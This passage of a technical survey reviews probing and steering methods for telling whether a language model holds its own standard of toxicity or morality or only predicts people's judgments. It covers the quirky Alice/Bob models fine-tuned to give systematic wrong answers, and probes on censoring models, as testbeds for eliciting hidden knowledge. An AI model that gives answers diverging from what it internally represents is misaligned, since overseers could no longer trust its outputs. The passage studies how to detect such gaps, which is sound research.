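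Cho and colleagues also computed a direction for each kind of value from contrasting examples, such as 48 good and 48 bad actions. In Qwen2.5-7B, scores along the grammar direction depended on a sentence's morality as well as its grammar, as did the model's own ratings. The direction therefore differed from people's ratings in the same way the model's answers did, which partly separates H from the model's own judgment. Reversing the moral component of the activations also raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55, so this mixing of values affects the model's answers.

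For morality, however, the study can't separate the candidates, because Qwen2.5-7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's, which leaves almost no disagreement to test. The study also can't separate J from M for grammar, since the model might have been poorly estimating how people would rate the sentences.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) drew on moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgments draw on several distinct concerns, here care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They took short scenarios that psychologists had written for each concern and used GPT-5-mini to expand the set, with checks by people. They then computed a direction for each concern in 14 models and tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled.

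In all seven base models, every direction separated posts about its concern from the comparison posts, though some did so weakly, with the lowest AUROCs just above 0.55. Steering along the directions changed answers to a moral questionnaire in the expected way in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. This is evidence that the directions affect what models say about morality, but a model could answer a questionnaire by estimating what a typical person would say, so the result fits J as well as M. Yu and colleagues also kept only posts with a single, high-confidence label, which removed many of the contested posts that could have distinguished J or M from H.

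The labels in Reblitz-Richardson (2026), *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote pairs of moral and neutral sentences from hand-written examples. Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe for each of six moral concerns on small base models. The six probe directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Six probes for non-moral concepts such as tense and topic, built the same way, averaged only 0.013. The moral concerns therefore seem to share something but remain distinct.

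Reblitz-Richardson notes that the shared part could be emotional charge, because moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones. A more basic obstacle to finding M here is that the labels record whether a sentence has moral content, not whether the action in it is right or wrong. A model could detect that a sentence concerns loyalty without evaluating anything.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, had GPT-4o write 800 sentences for each of ten values, such as equality and curiosity, half of them relevant to the value. GPT-4o also scored how strongly each word in short explanations of these sentences evoked the value. Probes trained on these scores also responded to stories that illustrated a value without naming it, and to the reasoning behind decisions. Three other language models rated the stories, and their ratings agreed with the probes. The study doesn't include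 the human category, H, so it can't compare H with anything.

Steering shifted the six models' choices, for example between searching for treasure and going home safely, but it didn't change how they judged abstract descriptions of a value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors. They also consider a simpler explanation, that the models were already nearly certain about the abstract descriptions. The researchers had left out cases where a model was nearly certain from the stories and decisions, but not from the abstract descriptions. The shift in choices meets one requirement for M, but the probes learned how relevant a text is to a value, and a text can be highly relevant to equality while arguing against it.

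Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, labelled the models' own reasoning about moral problems. GPT-OSS-120B read each step and divided 100 points among five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Probes on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B predicted this division with 17% to 22% less error than a baseline that used only the step number.

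To check a sample of GPT-OSS-120B's divisions, three people made their own, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.859 with the model's. This is weak evidence that people see the same theories in the reasoning, because someone could score that high without reading the argument. If GPT-OSS-120B gave the theories 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 points, a person who gave each theory 20 points would reach a similarity of 0.89. The probes may have learned GPT-OSS-120B's way of describing an argument instead of the principles that Llama and Qwen applied.

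## Ruling out the wording and testing whether the model uses the direction

A probe can predict the crowdworkers' votes, or even the model's own choices, from information the model never uses. Several controls can help check for this, and it makes sense to start with the ones that take the least work. Intervening on a model takes effort, and the result means little if the probe's direction only detects swear words.

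### Random labels

A flexible probe might memorise its labels instead of reading a category from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can memorise. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't represent these random tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

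| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but it was far better at memorising. The control also changed which layer looked best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%, against 96.6% on the second) but more selective on its second (31.4, against 26.0 on the first), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise in the first. A toxicity researcher who picks the layer with the highest accuracy could end up with the one where individual words are easiest to recognise.

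The control needs adapting for comments because most comments, unlike words, appear only once. If each comment gets its own random label, no probe can beat guessing on held-out comments, and that result would rule out little more than a technical fault, such as the same comments appearing in both training and test data. A more useful control gives each news article a random label and applies it to all the comments on that article. If a probe can predict these labels on held-out comments, it can recognise articles, so a probe trained on the crowdworkers' labels may have learned which articles attract abuse.

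*What are They Thinking?* adds a second check by compressing the activations to fewer numbers before training the probe. If accuracy hardly falls, the probe needed few weights, so it is less likely to have constructed the category itself.

Selectivity has no natural threshold. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated the control task on a model with random weights and accuracy fell substantially, so success on random labels depends on the activations as well as the probe. High selectivity doesn't rule out that the probe relies on wording, since a probe that only counts insults would also fail to predict random labels.

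### What the activations add to the text

There is a more basic objection to probing. A model computes its activations from the text by a fixed procedure, and processing can lose information about a label but can't create any. Therefore

information about the label in the activations ≤ information about the label in the text

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) shows that the two amounts are equal if every sentence produces different activations. It argues that a probe learning a task is no different from the activations encoding the answer, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. It also questions whether probing for linguistic properties is well-founded.

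*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) replies that an encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the readable version, but someone without the key can use only the readable one. The paper therefore measures usable information, which is how much a particular kind of probe can extract. This answers the objection if the researcher claims only that the model has put the information in a form that a linear probe can read.

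Their method, conditional probing, measures what the activations add to a baseline:

1. Train a probe on the baseline's features alone, such as word counts.
2. Train a second probe on those features and the activations together.
3. Subtract the first probe's performance from the second's.

Comparing separate probes on the text and the activations can be misleading. Suppose half of 100 comments are toxic. The wording determines the label for 80 of them but gives no clue about the other 20, which are veiled insults or harmless jokes. The activations determine the label for only those 20. The text baseline then provides 0.8 bits of information per comment and the activations provide 0.2. Subtracting the baseline gives −0.6, which makes the activations look worse than useless. Together, the text and activations provide 1 bit, so conditional probing correctly measures the activations' added contribution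 as 0.2 bits.

Hewitt and colleagues found that the choice of method can change the result. In RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, the usual comparison suggested that part-of-speech information faded in later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information available from the word itself faded, while the rest lasted much longer. For sentiment, which is closer to toxicity, the two methods showed the same pattern across layers.

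Wording explains much about toxicity labels. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier using only words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.903 for toxicity, compared with 0.952 and 0.926 for probes on two language models. The comparison favors the text classifier because it was trained on labelled examples from the test dataset, while the probes were transferred to that dataset without any. Still, the text classifier achieved about 90% to 95% of the probes' improvement over guessing.

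The choice of baseline determines what a positive result rules out. If activations improve on word counts, the probe may still be relying on simple phrases or negation. If they improve on a good text-encoding model, wording is a much less likely explanation. But such an encoder may have learned what people find offensive, so a failure to improve on it doesn't show that the probed model lacks the concept. A gain also doesn't distinguish between H, J and M, because the second probe still learned to predict the crowd's labels.

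### Features that accompany the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed how well a probe can perform when none of its training images contain the concept. They worked with ResNet50, a network that classifies images. For each of 148 concepts, such as "horse", they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected 50 images without a horse that the probe misclassified as containing one, perhaps because they showed a pasture, and trained a second probe to separate these misclassified images from other images without horses.

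The second probe's training data contained no horses, but such probes averaged 74% accuracy when tested on the real concepts, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The directions of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". Much of the ordinary probes' accuracy therefore seems to come from things that tend to appear alongside the object.

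The researchers propose three measures of concept alignment, meaning how well a probe captures the intended concept:

- Hard accuracy is accuracy after replacing each image's background with a random one.
- The segmentation score is the share of the evidence for the concept that comes from the part of the image containing the object.
- Augmentation robustness measures how little the score moves when an edit, such as flipping the image, leaves the object in place.

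In the main comparison, the accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 82.9% on normal images to 55.1% on random backgrounds, where guessing gives 50%. Only 16% of the evidence these probes used came from the object. Probes trained with outlines of the objects, and with the same weights at every position in the image, were the most accurate on random backgrounds, at 60.7%, but reached only 72.8% on normal images. Choosing the probe with the highest accuracy on normal images would therefore have selected a less well-aligned one. Part of the fall may have come from the network itself, which can process images poorly when pasted backgrounds look unnatural.

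Robustness scores are harder to interpret. The formula is

robustness = 1 − average of |d·Δx| ÷ |Δx|

where d is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and Δx is the change in activations after the edit. Ordinary probes scored 0.938 when the background changed, which sounds excellent. But in a space of 1,000 dimensions, a random direction that detects nothing would score about 0.975 on average, because random directions are nearly perpendicular to almost everything. Researchers should therefore report the score of random directions alongside the probe's.

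All three measures have rough equivalents for text. For hard accuracy, a researcher can collect examples of polite abuse and friendly swearing. For segmentation, people can mark the abusive words, although activations at one word also carry information about earlier ones. For robustness, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest changing spelling, capitalisation or even the language. They warn that this test loses its value if the probe was trained on the same edits.

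Value-laden concepts complicate these tests. Putting a horse on a beach doesn't change whether it is a horse, but respelling an insult so that it looks like a joke may make it less toxic, so the edited comments need new ratings. The second-probe experiment also needs a change, because some comments that the first probe classifies as toxic but the crowd rated harmless may be ones the model itself evaluates as toxic. A second probe trained on them could then be detecting M instead of an irrelevant cue. Using only comments that both the crowd's ratings and the model's choices mark as harmless reduces this risk.

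### Separate in the activations, mixed in the output

Even if a direction detects only one concept, intervening on it may change others too. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with four known properties: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. This let them control how often two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together in the training data.

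Probes identified the properties about equally well until the correlation between two of them passed 0.5, then did worse. Crowdworkers' labels may correlate more strongly than that with profanity, so it is worth measuring such correlations before training. When two properties correlate completely, the labels can't distinguish them, as in Jayabahu's game.

The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a small number of active features chosen from a large learned set. Most features tracked a single property. But when the researchers steered the feature most closely tied to a property, others changed too. They measured

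selectivity = change in the target property ÷ total change in unrelated properties

This quantity, which is different from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, averaged between 0.25 and 0.84 across the autoencoders and models compared, so the unrelated properties together usually changed more than the target. Their total covers every value of the other three properties, so each value may have changed only slightly.

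Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features didn't interfere with each other, but each affected several properties. A toxicity researcher therefore has to measure side effects directly, for example on sentiment, politeness and the model's general willingness to help. The experiment steered autoencoder features rather than probe directions, but nothing about a probe's training would prevent the same problem.

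### Steering, ablation and erasure

To find out whether a model uses a direction, a researcher has to change the activations and watch what the model does. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes both reading and steering a variable as a stricter test than doing either alone, because a model can carry information that has no effect on its output.

Steering adds the direction to the activations at a chosen layer:

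x′ = x + αd

The number α sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the other way. The researcher chooses the layer and strength on one set of comments, then measures the effect on another. The researcher also tests random directions of the same size to see how much any disturbance would change the output. The text should stay fluent, because a model that produces nonsense will fail to polish any comment, which could be mistaken for declining. A successful test shows that the direction can influence behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it.

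Ablation removes what the activations already contain along the direction:

x′ = x − (d·x)d

The probe now gives every comment the same score, b. If the model's choices change more than they do after removing a random direction, the model probably relied on this one. If they don't change, the model may have the same information elsewhere. For example, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding a language direction reliably changed the language a model wrote in, but removing it didn't fully erase the model's information about which language to use. Gilg and colleagues found a similar gap between the effects of adding and removing their preference direction.

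Erasure tries to remove every linear trace of a label. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) uses a method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a probe to predict the label.
2. Remove its direction from the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when new probes do no better than always giving the most common answer.
5. Run the model with the altered activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

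Training new probes is essential because a frozen probe fails after the first removal even if plenty of information remains. Repeated removals can damage unrelated information. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found that mean projection and LEACE remove the target more precisely.

Mean projection removes only the direction between the average activations for the two labels. Removing this one direction can be enough because the toxic and harmless comments then have the same average activation, and therefore the same average on any linear score. Because logistic loss is convex, spreading scores around their average never lowers the expected loss. A linear probe therefore can't do better than giving every comment the same score.

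The precision of an erasure is relative to the labels. If comments labeled toxic are also angrier, erasing "toxicity" removes some of the anger. To meet the conditions of Harding's test of whether the model uses a direction, the researcher should check whether new probes can still detect anger and profanity after the erasure.

### Removing only what the probe reads

Palit and colleagues ran a finer-grained test using the features they had decomposed Gemma-2-2B's computations into. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to the probe's score and, separately, which contributed to the model's most likely next token. They then removed either the features that appeared in only one trace or those that appeared in both.

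| Features removed | Toxicity score (102.5 before) | Next token changed | Truthfulness score (41.9 before) | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the probe's trace | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next token's trace | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both traces | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Removing about 190 features that only the toxicity probe relied on cut its score by 60% without changing the next token for any prompt. Doing the same for sentiment lowered the score from 28.3 to −12.1, again without changing any next token. Palit and colleagues conclude that the model represents concepts and produces its output through largely separate mechanisms.

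The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the probe partly reads features that affect the output. The features that appeared in both traces contributed heavily to the toxicity score, and removing them changed the next token in 38% of cases. Removing the first group had a small effect on the next token, but this was to be expected because the group contained only features that were unimportant for that token according to the trace.

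Next-token prediction is also a limited test, because the most likely token after a toxic sentence may be a comma however the model evaluates the sentence. Removing the direction could leave that prediction unchanged but still change whether the model agrees, several sentences later, to polish the comment. To test for M, a researcher would have to trace and measure that decision instead.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) found a less extreme result with a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B. Removing features that the probe shared with the model changed up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that only the probe used and 1% for random ones. The features closest to the probe's direction overlapped by only about 12% with those that had the largest effect on the output. A probe's weights therefore can't show which parts of its score the model uses.

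### Acting on what other people think

Suppose that steering towards "toxic" makes a model decline to polish the remark about the council's defenders, while steering along random directions has no effect. The model may evaluate the remark as abusive, or it may expect readers to find it abusive and decline because its training rewarded answers that people approved of. In the second case, the direction carries J, and J affects the model's choice.

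Ablation and erasure can't distinguish these cases either. If a model uses its estimate of people's judgment to choose an action, removing the estimate will change what it does. More precise interventions wouldn't help, because the effect on the choice would be the same in both cases.

As a counterpart to the changed-preference test, the researcher could keep the comment the same but vary people's judgment of it, by telling the model that nine in ten members of the forum consider such remarks harmless. A probe that reads J for that audience should then give a lower score, while the score from a probe that reads M should change only if the model's own evaluation does.

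The researcher can also steer the model along the direction and check whether two outputs change. The first is the model's prediction of how many people would object. The second is a choice in which nobody's reaction matters, such as which of two comments to use as filler in a file that no one will read. If only the prediction changes, the direction probably carries J. If only the choice changes, M is more likely. If both change, J may influence the choice, or the model may use one variable for both purposes, as Berg and Kaiser's results suggest is possible.

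The model's own evaluation of toxicity may not be completely separable from J. To apply the Civil Comments definition, the model has to estimate whether a comment would make people leave a discussion, so its evaluation would depend on J.

### When a probe or an intervention finds nothing

A failed probe may only mean that the test was too weak. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes an auditor who looks for gender information in the same model using three sets of sentences. Her probe has an AUROC of 1.0 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". The AUROC falls to 0.70 on a realistic collection in which about 70% of the sentences mention no demographic attribute, and to 0.55 on a smaller sample of 100 sentences in which even fewer sentences mention one.

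Hai and Li explain the fall with two quantities. The purity α (unrelated to steering strength) is the share of texts that carry the relevant information. The separation s is the distance between the two groups' average activations, measured relative to the spread within each group. If the remaining texts have random labels and activations halfway between the groups, the best possible AUROC is

α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

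Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The three terms cover pairs in which both texts carry the information, only one does, or neither does. If α is 0.3 and separation is perfect, the sum is 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245, or about 0.76. Under these assumptions, the limit also applies to nonlinear probes.

Contested comments can lower a toxicity probe's AUROC in the same way. If raters are evenly divided, the final label is close to a coin flip. In a test set where 70% of the labels are coin flips, even a probe that captures the crowd's standard perfectly can't exceed an AUROC of about 0.76. Hai and Li confirmed their formula on six models, for gender, race, religion and age, where explicit words such as "Christian" mark the relevant texts. Contested comments fit the formula's assumptions less well, so the limit is only a guide.

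They also calculate how many test items an audit needs. For weak signals, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, the number is roughly

n ≈ [5.1 ÷ (sα)]²

With s at 1, the audit needs about 290 items if α is 0.3 and about 2,600 if α is 0.1. Cross-validation, which trains and tests on different parts of the same data in turn, makes chance results more variable, and the correction Hai and Li recommend for this nearly doubles both sample sizes. In a sample of 100 items, the AUROC varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the auditor's 0.55 is no evidence that the model lacks the information. Hai and Li recommend reporting such a result as "underpowered" instead of "unbiased".

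Even with a large sample, a probe's failure to find a concept doesn't prove that the model lacks it. The model may store the concept in a form that a linear probe can't read, or at a layer or word position that the researcher didn't test.

Interventions can fail for similar reasons. Jayabahu found no consistent effect when steering at up to 8.6% of the activations' typical size, although larger doses did change behaviour. In one of these tests, the model never told rivals the truth even without steering, so steering it towards more lying couldn't have had a visible effect. A toxicity researcher should likewise choose comments that the model polishes about half the time, so that the rate can rise or fall.

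It also helps to include an intervention that should work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) planned such a check for an experiment on how models reach their final answers. The researchers steered the activations at the point where the model states its answer. This should have changed the answer, but it stayed the same on all 400 items. Following a rule they had set in advance, the researchers called the steering test uninterpretable and drew no conclusion about whether the model used the direction.

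## Trying the method on models whose answer is known

Nobody can check whether these tests give the right answer on an ordinary model, because nobody knows which concept the model uses. An experimenter can instead train a model to use concepts chosen in advance, then see whether the tests find them. If a method can't distinguish two concepts that the experimenter trained into the model, there is little reason to trust its results on toxicity.

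### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early experiment of this kind. It fine-tuned (further trained) eight language models with up to 12 billion parameters separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the arithmetic set, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 41 + 22 = 73 true and 41 + 22 = 63 false.

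Bob's errors resemble annotators' errors because he takes plausible shortcuts. To judge whether a film review is positive, he only checks whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words, as a hurried crowdworker might. To judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he only checks whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never". Mallen and colleagues took this rule from a known annotation artifact, a pattern that annotators' habits leave in a dataset. Random mistakes would average out over many labels, but a probe can learn a shortcut like Bob's as easily as it learns the truth.

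The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice's name, using her labels. On those prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so the labels can't be used to tell which of the two a probe has learned (the aliasing described earlier). They then tested the probes on Bob's prompts, using only questions where Alice and Bob disagree. An AUROC of 1 means the probe matches Alice's labels, and 0 means it matches Bob's.

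The probes mostly followed Alice, even while the model was giving Bob's answers. To summarise the results, Mallen and colleagues calculated

gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe that reads Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict the truth on Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the researchers trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%, with an average AUROC of 0.79, a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. This harder test included questions on which Alice and Bob agree. Recovery also varied by subject, from 40% on science questions to 92% on whether a city is in the northern hemisphere. This range excludes questions about capital cities and authors, where the floor and ceiling were too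 close together for the percentage to mean much.

Probes on middle layers were more reliable than those on late layers, which sometimes copied the model's output. This makes sense because the last layers prepare the next word, which on Bob's prompts is Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer that achieved at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over guessing. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, where guessing gives 0.50, that is the earliest layer at 0.88 or above. A toxicity researcher can use the same rule because it needs only held-out data of the kind used in training.

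The reverse experiment is more troubling for anyone who trains probes on crowdworkers' labels. Probes trained on Bob's prompts and labels didn't switch to the model's correct answers when the researchers applied them to Alice's prompts, so they tended to keep matching Bob's answers on questions where Alice and Bob disagree. The activations apparently carried both sets of answers whichever character was speaking, and each probe found the set it was trained on. A probe trained on the crowd's labels could likewise recover the crowd's category from a model that acts on a different one.

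*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) later repeated the experiment on Mamba, a model that carries earlier text forward in a compressed memory instead of looking back at every token. Probes trained on Alice's prompts again predicted her answers on Bob's.

*Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction on Qwen3-32B before any fine-tuning, then applied it unchanged to 15 versions of the model that had learned different "worlds", each a set of claims to accept. On 200 ordinary true and false statements, the direction's AUROC stayed between 0.94 and 1.00. A frozen probe can therefore still work after fine-tuning, which makes it useful for comparing models with different planted concepts.

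Other researchers have looked for naturally occurring cases. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) trained truthfulness probes on Chinese models that censor some of their answers. These models are more realistic than Alice and Bob, but the experimenter has less control over what they have learned.

### Searching without labels

Toxicity has no correct labels like Alice's, so an obvious response is to train a probe without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this, called contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

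The method turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It takes the model's activations for both and subtracts the average of all the "Yes" texts from one and the average of all the "No" texts from the other, so that the probe can't succeed just by recognising the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimises the average of

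[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. The loss doesn't indicate which side of the probe is "true", so the researcher has to decide afterwards.

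Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a model's activations besides truth would satisfy these conditions. Across five models and ten datasets, the probes were 71.2% accurate on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. When they misleadingly put wrongly answered questions before the real one, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy didn't fall.

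The method did less well on the quirky models. It recovered 54% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they trained it on everything, including Bob's prompts. The extra data made the probes worse, even though a method that needs no labels is supposed to let researchers use all the data.

### Any yes-or-no feature will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss can't single out truth. Take any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains the letter z. Then define a probe by

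p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so both terms of the loss are 0. This probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, though it detects only whether a question contains a z.

The theorem doesn't imply that a linear probe can compute every such feature, or that training would find it. But the feature could equally be M ("most readers would call this toxic") or J ("this is toxic by the model's own standard"). Both are consistent under negation, so the loss doesn't favor either.

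Farquhar and colleagues showed that the problem arises in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They added a sentence to each review saying whether someone called Alice thought it was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. Probes trained without labels predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. Probes trained with sentiment labels still worked, so the model's activations did contain information about sentiment.

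Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation for this result than a probe finding J when the researcher wanted the truth. Each text contained Alice's verdict and ended with a verdict of its own, so a probe could score well just by detecting whether the same word appeared twice. In another test, they added "Banana" to half the reviews and "Shed" to the rest, and many of the probes learned to tell those words apart instead.

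A third experiment removed the repeated word. In a few worked examples, Alice classified texts by topic and always answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't give her answer to the final text. The contrast-consistent probes differed only in their random starting weights, but when the final text was about a company, almost half predicted the wrong answer Alice would have given and the rest predicted the right one. Two other label-free methods mostly gave the right answer.

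Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, couldn't reproduce this third result on three other models, where the ordinary method was highly accurate. So the evidence that label-free probes pick up an unstated opinion is weak, though the theorem still applies.

### Attempts to repair the method

Laurito and colleagues also proposed a remedy for distractions such as Alice's stated opinion. They average the activations of the "Yes" and "No" versions of each text, which leaves mostly what the two versions share. They then group texts with similar averages and subtract each group's mean activations instead of the whole dataset's. If one group contains the texts in which Alice approves and another those in which she disapproves, the subtraction removes her opinion. On Mistral-7B, this raised the average accuracy for sentiment from 0.56 to 0.77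 when her opinion was present.

Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy assumes the group averages carry no information about the answer. This assumption would be risky for toxicity. An insulting comment is insulting in both versions, so the procedure might put toxic comments in one group and harmless ones in another. "Yes, this is toxic" would then be true throughout the first group, and subtracting that group's average would remove the difference the probe is supposed to find.

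The remedy also does not separate what a model represents as true from what a character in the prompt would say. Laurito and colleagues prompted the model to judge claims either directly or as the careful "Professor Smith". Accuracy was 0.65 with the direct prompt and 0.76 with the professor prompt, both almost the same as without the remedy.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied contrast-consistent search to value-laden statements. They kept the loss and added two checks on pairs such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". One check, the contradiction index, is

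p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

The index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, and gives the "No" versions 0.08 and 0.86, the index is about 0.20. The other check, polar consistency, tests whether accepting one statement goes with rejecting its opposite.

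The researchers tested 16 models. In the larger ones, the two checks changed much more when the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless "ttt" than when they used a different kind of opposing statement, so at least in these models the checks respond to negation and not just to an extra word. In the smaller ones, few layers separated safe statements from harmful ones, and the checks hardly changed. But the researchers decided which statements were harmful, so their measure of accuracy still depends on a human category. Many of the harmful statements are also false, so a probe for truth could separate the pairs. Like other tests of consistency, neither check can distinguish M from J.

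A broader test suggests that label-free probes find whatever is most prominent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used Civil Comments, among other datasets. The task was to identify sexually explicit comments, but every method except one produced labels that matched the crowd's toxicity labels about as well as its explicitness labels, or better. Toxicity is evidently easy to find in a model's activations, which helps anyone who wants to predict H, but this doesn't show whose version of toxicity the probe found.

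Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics solutions with political value claims. They thought the political claims should receive intermediate scores, since these have no agreed answer, but the methods were nearly as confident about them as about the mathematics. The researchers call this overconfidence. The scores might reflect the model's own views, as a researcher looking for M would hope, but they could equally reflect whether a claim sounds liberal or conservative.

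Label-free methods can also miss a category that only the labelers use. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a method that searches for labels a model finds consistent and easy to predict from one another. In the test, the "correct" answer was always the poem that mentioned the sun, but the model was told only to pick the better poem. The method did no better than guessing. Dropping the labels therefore removes the bias towards the crowd's category but adds no information about the model's own.

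### Reading a character's belief and the facts separately

It would be easier to tell M from J if models kept the two apart internally, and there is some evidence that they do this with facts. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used short stories in which a character may or may not know what has happened. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and trained probes on Mistral-7B's attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens.

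Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not predict whether Noor believed it, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers did so with more than 80% accuracy. Some heads allowed both predictions.

Zhu and colleagues then steered the model towards the state in which the character believes a false statement. Mistral's accuracy on questions about characters with false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while steering along random directions had no effect. Its accuracy on characters with true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories for which it answered both kinds of question correctly only rose from 37% to 38%. Steering may mostly have pushed DeepSeek-7B towards one type of answer.

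The finding makes it plausible that a model could also keep its own evaluation of a comment separate from its estimate of other people's. But the story describes who saw what, so the character's belief and the facts differ for a clear reason. A comment contains no event that separates readers' evaluations of it from the model's, and Berg and Kaiser's results suggest that models may use one variable for both.

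### What planted concepts can't show

The quirky models differ from the toxicity case because their questions have correct answers, which the original models could often work out before Mallen and colleagues trained them. A probe for Alice's answers could therefore draw on knowledge of arithmetic or geography from the original training. In the toxicity case, neither the crowd's view of a harsh political remark nor the model's has that advantage over the other.

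Fine-tuning also taught the models Bob's rules quickly, on top of what they had already learned. If a model has its own evaluation of toxicity, that evaluation probably developed over its whole training, from many overlapping sources, and may be spread more widely through its activations. The method of fine-tuning also made some difference. The best probes recovered 76% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues trained a small added set of weights, and 69% when they updated all of a model's weights.

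The planted concepts were also unusually easy to keep apart, because a single name indicated which rule the model should use. When prompts for Mistral-7B varied in wording as well, the share of the gap recovered by contrast-consistent search fell from 67% to zero, while the best labelled method fell only from 87% to 83%. An ordinary model gets no signal for when to use its own standard and when to use the crowd's.

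### A test with two planted groups of annotators

An equivalent test for toxicity would plant two standards that are both defensible. Suppose groups A and B both object to threats and slurs. Only A objects to swearing at things, as in "this bloody council website", and only B objects to contempt without swear words, as in the remark about the council's defenders. The experiment could then run as follows:

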